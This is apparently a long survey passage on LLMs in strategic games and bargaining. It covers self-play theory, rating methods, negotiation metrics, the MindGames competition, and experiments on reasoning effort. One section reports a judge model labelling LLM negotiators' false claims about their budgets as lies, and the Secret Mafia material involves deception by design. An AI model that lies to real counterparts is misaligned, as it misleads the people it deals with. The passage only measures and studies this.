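In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), Perolat, Munos and colleagues proved that, under a broad family of learning rules, strategies in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information keep returning close to where they started if the equilibrium mixes all the moves. The result can be worse when strategies are updated in finite steps. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) describes an earlier finding that one popular rule then drifts away from such an equilibrium altogether.

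One remedy is to average strategies over time. In fictitious play, each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones, and the exploitability of that average goes to zero. Regret minimization also uses an average. A player's regret for a move is how much more they would have earned by always making it, and a simple version of the method plays each move with probability proportional to its positive regret. If both players' average regret goes to zero in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, though their current strategies may keep cycling.

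Averaging is awkward for a neural network, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. A developer could store many old versions and pick one at random before each game, but most would rather use the final model. Regularization makes that possible by penalizing distance from a reference policy. Rudolph and colleagues give the update for one such method, magnetic mirror descent, which in the notation used for GRPO is

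$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

where *q*(*a*) is the value of move *a* and η is a step size. The last term limits the size of each step, much as clipping does. The middle term is the drift penalty from GRPO. In rock-paper-scissors, a pull toward equal probabilities makes the product rise until it reaches 1/27. In most games the pull also shifts the equilibrium slightly, and Perolat and colleagues remove the shift by solving the penalized game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating.

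In Savcı's (2026) experiments in *GARIP*, training collapsed into an exploitable policy in 10 of 40 runs when the reference policy was reset every 200 updates, but never when the reference was a running average with the same mean age. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, found that the reference also determines which equilibrium training reaches. In Kuhn poker, a reference that gave each action equal probability led to a first player that bluffed with about 18% of jacks. All of the first player's equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker do equally well against a perfect opponent, so the choice among them matters only against imperfect ones.

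Ordinary reinforcement learning may be enough for two-player zero-sum games if developers tune it well. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs on five games, including a version of liar's dice. Methods built on fictitious play or regret minimization did no better than general-purpose ones such as PPO. But the general-purpose methods used more regularization than is usual when there is no opponent, and most developers of reasoning models have dropped one form of it, the drift penalty. Training settings that work for mathematics could therefore leave a model cycling between strategies in a game. The result may also not apply to very different games, since four of the five were variants of tic-tac-toe or Hex.

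### More players and mixed motives

An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees its player at least the game's value against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold in general when the players share some interests. In the version of the bicycle sale where both sides write down a price, $31 and $49 are both equilibria. Suppose one training run settles on $31 and another on $49. A buyer from the first and a seller from the second will never trade, because each uses the price that worked against its own copies. Together they lose the $20 they would have gained by trading.

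A third player can also break the guarantee. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example with two rivals and a bystander. Each rival can attack the other rival or the bystander, and the bystander can relax or defend. In one equilibrium, the rivals attack each other and the bystander relaxes, because a rival who attacked the bystander instead would win one point from the bystander and lose one to the other rival. But if both rivals attack the bystander at once, the bystander loses two points despite playing an equilibrium strategy. Three-player Kuhn poker has a milder version of the problem, since in some equilibria the second player can shift winnings between the other two without reducing their own.

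Bakhtin and colleagues saw the effect in seven-player Diplomacy without messages, where players must coordinate their attacks to make progress. They trained DORA twice from different random starting points, then played one copy from one run against six from the other. If the two runs were equally strong, the lone copy would get 14.3% of the points. It got 3.2%, and 7.5% when the runs were swapped, so each run had apparently learned conventions that the other did not share. A program whose self-play started from a model of human games scored 36.3% against six copies of a program trained on human data, compared with 11.0% for DORA.

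Self-play can still work without a theoretical guarantee. MacQueen and Wright point out that it produced a program that beat professionals at poker with more than two players. They argue that it worked because the strategies it learned stay in a part of the game that can almost be divided into separate two-player contests. Negotiation and Werewolf, where players need allies, seem less likely to divide this way.

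### Which message lost the game?

A hand of Kuhn poker has at most three moves, whereas a negotiation might have twenty messages. Working out how much each move or message contributed to the result is the credit assignment problem. Luck makes this harder. With the strategies in the table, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 1.2 chips, roughly twenty times the second player's average advantage of 1/18 of a chip. The two seats also have different expected results, so *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares first players only with other first players. Otherwise, training would penalize a perfect first player for having the worse seat.

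The credit due to a message depends on what would have happened without it. In simplified form, the definition that Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, uses is

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s_t,a_t]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s_t,a_t']$$

where *R* is the final reward, *s*_t is the full situation before turn *t*, *a*_t is the actual message and *a*′_t is an alternative. A developer can estimate this by returning to turn *t*, trying both messages and playing on to the end. With one alternative for each of twenty messages and eight continuations of every branch, that takes 320 continuations to analyse one negotiation.

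Zhang shows that when some of the situation is hidden, it can be impossible to tell from the transcript and the outcome even whether a move deserves positive or negative credit. If the buyer threatens to leave and the seller then drops to $38, the threat may have caused the drop, or it may have annoyed a seller who was about to offer $35. The effect of the threat also depends on the seller, so credit learned against one opponent may be wrong for the next.

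When the opponent is also learning, a strategy that wins now can lose later. If the first player bets every king and folds every queen to a bet, they win 1/18 of a chip per hand against a second player who never bluffs. If the second player learns to bluff with every jack, the same strategy loses 5/18 of a chip per hand. The usual proofs that reinforcement learning converges don't apply here because they assume a fixed environment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most training ignores how a player's actions will affect what others learn. A method called LOLA accounts for this by including a model of the opponent's next update.

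### What longer reasoning can and cannot do

Longer reasoning should help with calculation. A model could derive the one-in-three bluff in its trace by solving the equation above. Reasoning should also help a player keep track of earlier offers and claims, and it can improve the player's estimate of how the opponent plays. A first player who holds a queen and faces an equilibrium bet can work out that the bet is a bluff one time in four. After seeing many hands without a bluff, the player can lower that estimate and start folding.

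However, more reasoning cannot reveal the card, and under equilibrium play the chance stays at one in four. It also cannot reveal the seller's limit in a negotiation, unless the buyer uses a message to draw it out.

Reasoning alone also can't make a threat credible. The buyer may decide in her trace to leave if the price stays above $40, but the seller can't see that decision. If he keeps the price at $45, she can reconsider and settle for her $5 gain. A player who reconsiders carefully at every turn may therefore find it harder to carry out a costly threat than one who follows a simple rule. The buyer needs something outside the trace to commit herself, such as a binding instruction that the seller can check.

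### Predictions

These arguments give later experiments several things to test:

1. More reasoning should help most when the difficulty lies in calculation or in keeping track of known facts. It should help less when the outcome depends on a fact that no available move can reveal.
2. Without practice against opponents, models that are strong at mathematics may still be predictable. In Kuhn poker, a second player who bluffs with nearly all jacks or nearly none has not learned the mixed strategy, however good the reasoning looks.
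3. Self-play with suitable regularization should make a model hard to exploit in two-player zero-sum games. In negotiation and games that depend on allies, scores against copies should overstate how well the model does against other models or people.
4. Better calculation should increase betrayal where betrayal pays and nobody can retaliate. In a repeated game it could increase cooperation, because a player has to weigh the immediate gain against later punishment.
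5. Longer reasoning should not make a model's threats more believable. A careful reasoner may accept a small gain from a stubborn opponent more often than a player who follows a fixed rule.

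## How strategic performance is measured

Testing these predictions requires scoring play, and common scores can rank the same players differently. A buyer who walks away from most sales may still get the best average price, and a Werewolf player may win often because the other players keep making illegal moves.

### Win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of games a player wins. It depends on the strength of the opponents. The rate expected by chance depends on the game, and is one half in chess without draws and one third in a three-player game with one winner.

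Ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents. In the Elo system, which began in chess, player *i*'s expected score against player *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings, *R*:

$$E_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If *i* is rated 430 points higher, the power of ten is 10^(−1.075), or about 0.084, so the expected score is 1/1.084, or about 92%. Over 100 games, that could mean 92 wins and 8 losses, or 84 wins and 16 draws.

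Chess organisations update ratings as games finish, so the result depends partly on the order of play. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve between games, so researchers can fit all its results at once. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j},\qquad R_i=400\log_{10}\gamma_i$$

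The second equation converts strengths into Elo points. A 430-point lead means that one player is about 12 times as strong as the other.

Both systems assume that a single number can describe a player's strength, which makes ratings depend on the pool of opponents. Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of their games. That result alone implies a 191-point lead for A. Model C wins half its games against A but loses every game to B. If every pair plays equally often, A and B both average 62.5%, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives them the same rating. Adding a second copy of C to the pool puts B ahead of A, even though A still beats B in 75% of their games.

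Rating gaps also differ between games. Plomecka and colleagues rated 39 models, and the best and worst were 1,648 points apart in chess but only 346 in a combined rating for ten games.

TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, handles teams and games with more than two players. It describes each player's skill as a bell curve that starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. A surprising result moves the mean further than an expected one, and the curve generally narrows as the player completes more games. The rating still depends on the pool of players, and in a team game the system must infer each player's skill from the team's shared result.

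### Scores for bargaining

A negotiation has no winner in the usual sense. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, score negotiations from a business-school course by how much each side gains over its best alternative to a deal. If *u*ᵢ is the value of the deal to side *i* and *b*ᵢ is the value of that alternative, side *i*'s share of the surplus is

$$p_i=\frac{u_i-b_i}{(u_1-b_1)+(u_2-b_2)}$$

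At $38, the bicycle buyer gets $12 of the $20 surplus, or 60%. Suppose a tougher buyer insists on $33 and gets a deal half the time, while an easier one pays $38 and gets a deal 95% of the time. When there is a sale, the tougher buyer gets a larger share of the surplus, 85%. But if failed negotiations count as zero, the tougher buyer gains $8.50 on average and the easier one gains $11.40.

The deal rate has the opposite weakness, because a buyer can raise it by paying whatever the seller asks. Some deals are worse than no deal, so Zhu and colleagues also check whether each side did at least as well as it would have without one.

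Joint value is the total surplus the two sides create. In the bicycle sale it is $20 at any price between the limits, so it shows only whether they agreed. Joint value is more informative when a deal covers several issues. If a job candidate cares more about the start date than the employer does, the two can trade a later start for a lower salary and both gain. Two models could each take 60% of the surplus in separate negotiations while one of them routinely misses such trades, and only joint value would show the difference.

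To rank models, Zhu and colleagues use a Gaussian version of Bradley–Terry that takes account of the size of each result. For match *k* between models *i* and *j*, let *d*_k be *i*'s share minus *j*'s. Then

$$d_k\sim\mathcal N\big(g(\eta_k),\sigma^2\big),\qquad g(\eta)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}-1$$

$$\eta_k=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\gamma x_k+\phi_s$$

Here θ is a model's skill, and φ_s is the advantage of *i*'s role in scenario *s*. *x*_k is +1 if *i* speaks first and −1 if *j* does, so γ, which earlier stood for strength, now measures the advantage of speaking first. The function *g* limits the expected difference to the range from −1 to 1, and actual results vary around it with standard deviation σ.

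In the bicycle sale, *d* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which corresponds to an η of 0.41. If other matches show that speaking first adds 0.1 to a player's η and playing the buyer adds 0.2, then order and role account for −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 of the buyer's lead, because the buyer spoke second. The remaining 0.31 is the buyer's lead in skill. Two equally skilled players in the same positions would have split the surplus 52.5% to 47.5% on average, in the buyer's favor.

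The method fits all the matches at once, so their order doesn't matter. But it still gives each model a single skill score for all the scenarios in the fit. When Zhu and colleagues fitted two kinds of negotiation separately, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of 13 models in deals covering several issues and eleventh in haggling over a single price.

Plomecka and colleagues score every game, including a bargaining game, as a win, a draw or a loss. A 51–49 split then counts as much as a 90–10 split. A failed negotiation, which leaves both sides with zero, would count the same as an even split.

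### Distance from equilibrium play

Exploitability measures how much a perfect opponent could win, so it does not depend on a pool of opponents. To calculate it exactly, researchers need the probability of every move in every position, and with a language model they usually have to estimate these probabilities by sampling. If a model bluffs with 10 of 30 jacks in Kuhn poker, its true bluffing rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%. In a larger game, researchers can train an opponent to exploit the model, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with DORA, but that opponent may fail because it was poorly trained.

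Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee high winnings. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player would do better never to bluff against an opponent who always calls with a queen, but it still bluffs with a jack a third of the time. The bicycle sale with written prices has many equilibria, so distance from equilibrium cannot show which player bargained well.

### Lies labelled by a judge model

Reading thousands of transcripts for lies is slow, so researchers often use another language model to do it. Zhu and colleagues' judge model reads each transcript along with both sides' private instructions, which it must treat as the only facts. It labels a statement a lie if the speaker invents a fact, misstates their own private situation or misstates a rule. Vague claims, such as "the budget is tight", do not count. In one negotiation over clearing storm debris, a homeowner with a budget of $17,000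 said $9,500 was their true maximum, which the judge labelled a lie.

The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, so a model can lower it by sending more messages. The labels also don't establish an intention to deceive. In another transcript, a job candidate said an offer of $144,000 was $21,000 below the middle of the market range, but the gap was about $6,000 according to the candidate's instructions. The judge labelled this a lie too, but the model may have made an arithmetic mistake. Statements that are true but misleading don't count as lies.

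Zhu and colleagues describe the judge without comparing its labels with human labels, so a small difference between two models' lie rates is weak evidence that one model is more honest.

### Who the opponent is

A model playing a zero-sum game against a copy of itself averages a score of 50% no matter how well it plays. Negotiations between copies can show how much joint value a model creates, but the copies, like those of DORA, share habits that other players may not have.

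Matches against other models measure relative strength, but the pool of opponents changes as developers release new models and withdraw old ones. Researchers can compare models from different years by testing them against a fixed program, such as one that plays an equilibrium strategy in poker. However, developers can tune a model to beat that particular program.

People are the most relevant opponents for many uses, but they vary in skill and effort, and testing models against them takes much longer. Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiation sessions involving people and more than 25,000 between models, so the human results cover fewer scenarios and models.

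### The MindGames competition

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference and audits what its rankings measured. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games, most of them on an open ladder. The organisers then froze the submissions, reset the TrueSkill ratings and ran 4,264 final games. One division allowed only open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

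The competition used four games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 troops among three battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields takes the round.
- In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, three players chat and then each chooses to cooperate with or defect against each of the others, for five rounds.
- In Codenames, one member of each two-player team gives one-word clues to help a partner find the team's words on a board.
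- In Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf, two of the six players are secretly mafia and try to eliminate the rest.

Agents often made invalid moves, and each game handled these differently:

| Game | Final games | Games with an invalid move | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | None recorded | The software substitutes "cooperate" |
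| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the software corrects some other errors |

The Secret Mafia ranking partly rewarded agents for surviving other players' invalid moves. The top agent in the small-model division made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. One lower-ranked agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Only seven agents in that division qualified for the final ranking, so the leaders probably played against this agent often. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game, which left little time for deception or detective work.

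Codenames results reflected both skill and rule-following. Colonel Blotto results measured skill more clearly, at least near the top of the ranking. The three leading small-model agents made no fatal errors in 446 games, and their opponents forfeited only six. The ranking was less reliable lower down. The fourth-placed agent won about 73 of its 183 games, and 71 of those games ended because the opponent forfeited.

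Wang and colleagues also consider the prisoner's dilemma ranking relatively clean, but note that errors are absent partly because of the substitution rule. That rule counts a garbled move as a cooperative one, which is a problem for anyone studying cooperation. The scoring is also a poor guide to joint value, because whoever has the most points wins and ties count as wins. Three players who always cooperate finish with 30 points each, and three who always defect finish with 10 each, but all three win either way. The ranking measures how well an agent outscores its rivals and is little evidence of whether it can sustain cooperation.

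Eight of the twelve top entries used software to control the format of the model's output and keep it within the rules. There were two tracks, one for Secret Mafia and one for the other three games. Each had a small-model and an unlimited division, and the twelve are the top three from each division. In the small-model division, teams trained four of the six top entries on records of games. In the unlimited division, five of the six relied on a stronger model with prompts or added software. The sixth was In2AI's entry, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that the team trained with reinforcement learning. It won the three-game track in both divisions, ahead of entries built on GPT-5.

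Several Secret Mafia teams also separated private reasoning from public messages. Without this separation, mafia players sometimes revealed their role by including their reasoning in messages to the group.

### Harnesses and prompts

The software around a model, called a harness, supplies the rules, memory and prompts, and turns the model's text into moves. In one MindGames team's own tests of Secret Mafia, GPT-5-mini won 15% of games with minimal prompts and 70% when the harness called the model once to assess the other players and again to choose a move. This 55-point difference is larger than the gaps between models in many rankings.

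Adding software around a model does not always improve its win rate. Another team's small model won 25% of its games with a refined prompt, but only 16.7% after the team added a memory of earlier statements and deductions. Its win rate rose to 45% after the team trained it on games played by a stronger model in the same setup.

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models with and without a harness that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round. When negotiating a job offer with a copy of itself, Claude Opus 4.5 created 80% of the maximum joint value without the harness and 90% with it, while GPT-5 went from 96% to 97%. A harness can therefore narrow the gaps between models.

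The skill estimates with and without the harness seem to be on different scales. In single-price haggling, GPT-5's estimated skill exceeds Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.004 without the harness and 0.27 with it, even though GPT-5's average share of the surplus is 63% without it and 60% with it. Comparing rankings within each setup is safer than comparing skill estimates across them.

Plomecka and colleagues treat a model as a new entry when its harness changes. After updating the harness for eight models, they ran another 34,725 games to rate those models again.

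### Luck, sample size and cost

The second player in Kuhn poker has a small advantage, but luck affects the results so much that it takes about 1,900 hands for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by playing each deal twice and having the players swap seats the second time, so that each plays both hands.

Fifty games are too few to measure a win rate precisely. One MindGames agent won 41 of its 50 Secret Mafia games (82%), but its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. Against a single opponent, that range would correspond to a lead of about 140 to 390 Elo points.

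Win rates also depend on the role an agent is assigned. In one team's tests, successive versions of its Secret Mafia agent won 88% to 96% of games as mafia, but 16% to 60% as villagers. An agent that plays mafia more often will therefore have a higher overall win rate, even if it is no more skilled.

Larger samples can be expensive. Plomecka and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and its sister company Kaggle, run Game Arena, an ongoing comparison of models. Each poker match in Game Arena lasts 100 hands and costs about $36. Poker made up 20% of the matches but 73% of the spending.

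To save money, their scheduler plays fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. In most games, it starts with a target of *T* = 20 matches for each pair in each seating order. As results come in, it fits a Bradley–Terry model and calculates *q*, its confidence about which of the two is stronger. Up to *q* = 0.95, the target stays at 20. Above that, the new target, rounded down, is

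$$T_{\text{eff}}=\big(1-x^3\big)\,T,\qquad x=\frac{q-0.95}{0.05}$$

At *q* = 0.98, *x* is 0.6 and the target falls to 15. At *q* = 0.99, the target falls to 9. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises again. A new model plays the existing models, but most of the old pairs need no new matches.

By November 2026, the system had rated 39 models with 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 that equal allocation would have required. This cost $1.4 million instead of $3.8 million. The scheduler mistakenly counted each match in the two team games as four, which made its estimates seem more certain than they were and inflated the saving in those games. In the other eight games, it used 61.9% fewer matches than equal allocation would have.

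Plomecka and colleagues checked the method against a complete chess tournament of 18 models. The scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 matches and put 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when the same number of matches was spread evenly. They have not checked the method against complete records from the other nine games.

A combined rating leaves out how models differ from game to game, even with a more efficient schedule. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only four points apart overall. But GPT-5.6 Sol won their poker matches 118 to 82, while Claude Opus 5 came out ahead in every board game they played except chess.

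### What a trustworthy result must report

- The exact model, its reasoning effort, the prompt and the harness, including whether the model can see its earlier reasoning.
- The opponents, and whether they were copies, other models, fixed programs or people.
- The number of games and the uncertainty, with separate results for each role or seat.
- How the software handled invalid moves, how many games they decided, and the results without those games.
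- For bargaining, the deal rate and joint value as well as each side's share.
- For lies, the definition the judge used and how often its labels matched those of people.

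## Bargaining with more and with less reasoning

The cleanest way to test whether reasoning helps a bargainer is to have the same model negotiate under the same rules with reasoning on and off, or at several levels of effort. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) applied this design to moral questions, holding each model's weights fixed and changing one parameter in the request. That parameter was a cap on reasoning tokens for Anthropic, a named level for OpenAI and Google, and an on/off switch for Together AI, which hosts open models. A result for "low" effort on one company's models may therefore not carry over to another's.

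Comparing how a model bargains with its reasoning on and off measures what reasoning adds during play, but not the effect of the training that produced the model, because the model keeps its trained weights when reasoning is off. Even then, it might bargain better or worse than it would have without that training.

### GPT-5.2 at three effort levels

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 negotiate supply contracts. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether customers want about 80 units or about 40. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The quantity determines how much surplus the contract creates, and the payment divides that surplus between the two sides.

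Delay also has a price. If a side's profit is π and the two agree in round τ, the deal is worth

$$U=\delta^{\tau-1}\pi$$

to that side, where δ is its discount factor. The bicycle sale ended on the fifth offer, so with δ = 0.9 on both sides its $20 surplus would shrink to $13.12. With δ = 0.4, the buyer's $12 gain would be worth 31 cents. Without discounting, a deal in the ninth round counts as much as one in the first, and a test could not show any benefit from settling sooner.

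Both copies knew both discount factors. Liang and Xu varied these factors, the level of demand and which side opened, and ran 240 negotiations at each effort level:

| Effort | Mean rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after discounting | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

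All 720 negotiations ended in a deal. The models reached deals faster with more reasoning effort, though the gain from medium to high effort was too small to distinguish from chance. The contracts themselves hardly improved, but at 97% they had little room for improvement. In the game's equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average and keep 96.4% of the surplus after discounting. Going from low to high effort closed about 30% of the gap to that benchmark.

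Raising reasoning effort and using a stronger model have different effects. Across the nine models in the study, the most capable took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree and the weakest took 2.75, but the most capable created more surplus. Liang and Xu also ran a version with no discounting in the prompts, in which GPT-5.2 took 4.70 rounds instead of 3.60. They did not vary reasoning effort in that version, so it is unknown whether extra reasoning speeds up a negotiation when delay has no penalty.

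The fall in the buyer's share, from 41.4% to 36.5%, could be chance (*p* = 0.11). Even a firm null result would be weak evidence about bargaining power, because both copies always had the same effort level. Testing whether a high-effort buyer gets better terms from a low-effort seller would require pairing them.

Counting rounds also ignores how long a model takes to reason about each offer. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) set a time limit instead. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached a deal in 31.3% of negotiations with reasoning off and in none with it on. When it received explicit feedback about the time, the figures were 31.7% and 3.0%. Reasoning may have used up the time or made the model less willing to settle, and we can't tell which from the deal rates alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal in fewer than 4% of negotiations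 at every setting, which is too few to compare the settings.

*Late but Valuable* (2026), which tested decisions about whether to accept or continue, also gives reason to expect limited gains from high effort. On the same 1,200 cases, raising effort from low to medium made no detectable difference, nor did raising it from medium to high.

### Five buyers with reasoning on and off

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested buyers against a fixed seller, Qwen3-30B, so only the buyer could gain an advantage from reasoning. Each buyer negotiated four times over each of 128 products from Amazon listings. The buyer had a private budget and could send at most six messages, and the seller had a private cost. The buyer's score for a deal was its share of the surplus, from 0 if it paid its whole budget to 1 if it paid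 only the seller's cost. It scored 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget, which ended the negotiation.

The researchers used these untrained models as baselines for a buyer of their own, but five of the models appear both with reasoning and without. Each cell gives the result with reasoning on, then off:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals | Offers over budget |
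|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort / none) | 0.402 / 0.354 | 91.8% / 84.4% | 43.8% / 42.9% | 0% / 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.324 / 0.261 | 91.8% / 85.9% | 32.7% / 32.9% | 0% / 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.234 / 0.286 | 77.5% / 78.1% | 34.9% / 40.3% | 0.2% / 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.117 / −0.063 | 67.0% / 58.4% | 17.2% / 12.7% | 0.8% / 9.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.007 / −0.218 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 9.5% / 5.0% | 6.3% / 25.4% |

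Reasoning raised the reward of four of the five buyers. For GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b, the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain one model's gain and the other's loss. Even with reasoning "off", the prompt told every buyer to write a private "Thought" before its offer, so the comparison is between a long trace and a few sentences.

GPT-5.4 gained mostly by closing more deals. Its average reward is almost exactly its deal rate times its share of the surplus, minus a point for each offer over budget. By that formula, the higher deal rate accounts for about two-thirds of the 0.048 gain, while getting slightly better prices and making no more over-budget offers account for about a sixth each. DeepSeek-V3.1 did not get better prices. For Qwen3-30B, the drop in over-budget offers accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.21 gain.

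This fits the prediction that reasoning helps more with facts the buyer knows, such as its own budget, than with hidden ones, such as the seller's cost. The two weakest buyers got better prices with reasoning, but their prices without it were very poor.

Reasoning did not change how often gpt-oss-120b reached a deal, but it led the model to pay higher prices. When the researchers told the seller to beg for a higher price, however, gpt-oss-120b earned more with reasoning (0.226) than without it (0.171).

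The gaps shrank when GPT-5.4, at high effort, took over as the seller:

| Buyer | Reward with reasoning | Reward without | Gap | Gap against the weaker seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.182 | 0.146 | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

All the rewards fell as well, so GPT-5.4's gain is larger as a proportion, 25% instead of 14%. The published shares of surplus for this seller appear to count failed negotiations as zero. Dividing them by the deal rates suggests GPT-5.4 got about 20% of the surplus per deal with reasoning and 19% without, so it again gained mainly by closing more deals. The same correction gives DeepSeek-V3.1 about 14% with reasoning and 16% without. It broke even only because it made fewer offers over budget.

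When the seller was instructed to refuse nearly every offer, reasoning could hardly improve the results. GPT-5.4 closed 6.6% of deals with reasoning and 7.4% without it.

Switching reasoning off may leave a model worse than one built to answer directly, in which case the on/off gap overstates what reasoning adds. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, which answers without a long trace, earned 0.013. The switchable Qwen3-30B earned about the same with reasoning on, but only −0.218 with it off. After Liu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version on these negotiations, it earned 0.766, a much larger gain than the switchable model got from turning reasoning on.

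### Larger gains in cooperative games

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. Copies of each model played three games in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide items such as books and hats, which they value differently. In Air Balloon, they choose which items to keep without exceeding a weight limit. In Clean Up, each player sees one grid of letters, and the two must rearrange the letters until the grids match, so their interests don't conflict.

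Scores run from 0 to 100. Averaged over the games and languages, reasoning raised GPT-5 from 61.1 to 92.5, GPT-5-mini from 61.4 to 90.5 and Claude 4 from 62.6 to 86.6. Reasoning made GPT-5 almost four times as expensive to run. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini scored nearly as high as GPT-5 for less money.

These scores mostly reward joint value. In the half of Deal or No Deal where players pursue their own interests, the score measures whether either player could have gained without hurting the other. In Air Balloon, balanced outcomes score higher. A model would get no credit for taking most of the surplus, so these results do not conflict with the small effects on price that Liu and colleagues reported.

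In English, the benefit of reasoning for Claude 4 depended heavily on the task. Reasoning added 4 points in both Deal or No Deal and Clean Up, but 58 in Air Balloon, which requires a search through many combinations of weights and values, the kind of calculation where reasoning should help most. GPT-5 improved most in Deal or No Deal, from 32.3 to 87.9. Players in that game get no second chance if they break the message format, and games that break the rules count as failures, so better rule-following may account for part of the improvement. Players also have to learn what the other side values, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) examines separately whether negotiators act on what they infer.

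Two of the six pairs compare differently trained models rather than one model with reasoning turned on and off, so their results mix the effect of reasoning with that of training. The thinking version of Qwen-3 scored 75.0, against 19.0 for the separate instruction version. But a version of Llama 3.3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces did worse than Llama 3.3 itself, scoring 15.1 against 35.7.

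GPT-5's gain held up across languages, at 33 points in English, 37 in German and 25 in Italian. Claude 4 reasoned in the language of the game in 84% of German and Italian cases. Open models did so in only 6% and 3%. They usually reasoned in English while still negotiating in the right language, so someone auditing their German negotiations would mostly have to read English traces.

### One task spread over many turns

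Bargaining also requires a model to revise its view as messages arrive, and models do this badly even when nobody is working against them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and may not mention the melting until the fifth message.

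Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received a task one piece at a time than when they received it all at once. Scores fell because the models guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. The wording did not cause the drop, since models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces together as a list. Their best runs remained fairly good, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

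The two models that Laban and colleagues classed as reasoning models did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, while the other models kept between 50% and 66%. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later mistake for facts from the user. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also differ from the other models in their training, so this is not a controlled test of reasoning.

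A buyer could make a similar mistake by guessing the seller's limit from the opening price and never revising the guess. Bargaining may well be harder, since the simulated user eventually reveals everything, while a seller has reasons not to.

Newer models have narrowed the gap somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where users also changed their requests mid-conversation, accuracy fell by up to about 30%. On programming tasks, GPT-5.1 often reasoned at length and used up its 100 tool calls. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that look up documents, found at least one that kept nearly all its single-message performance.

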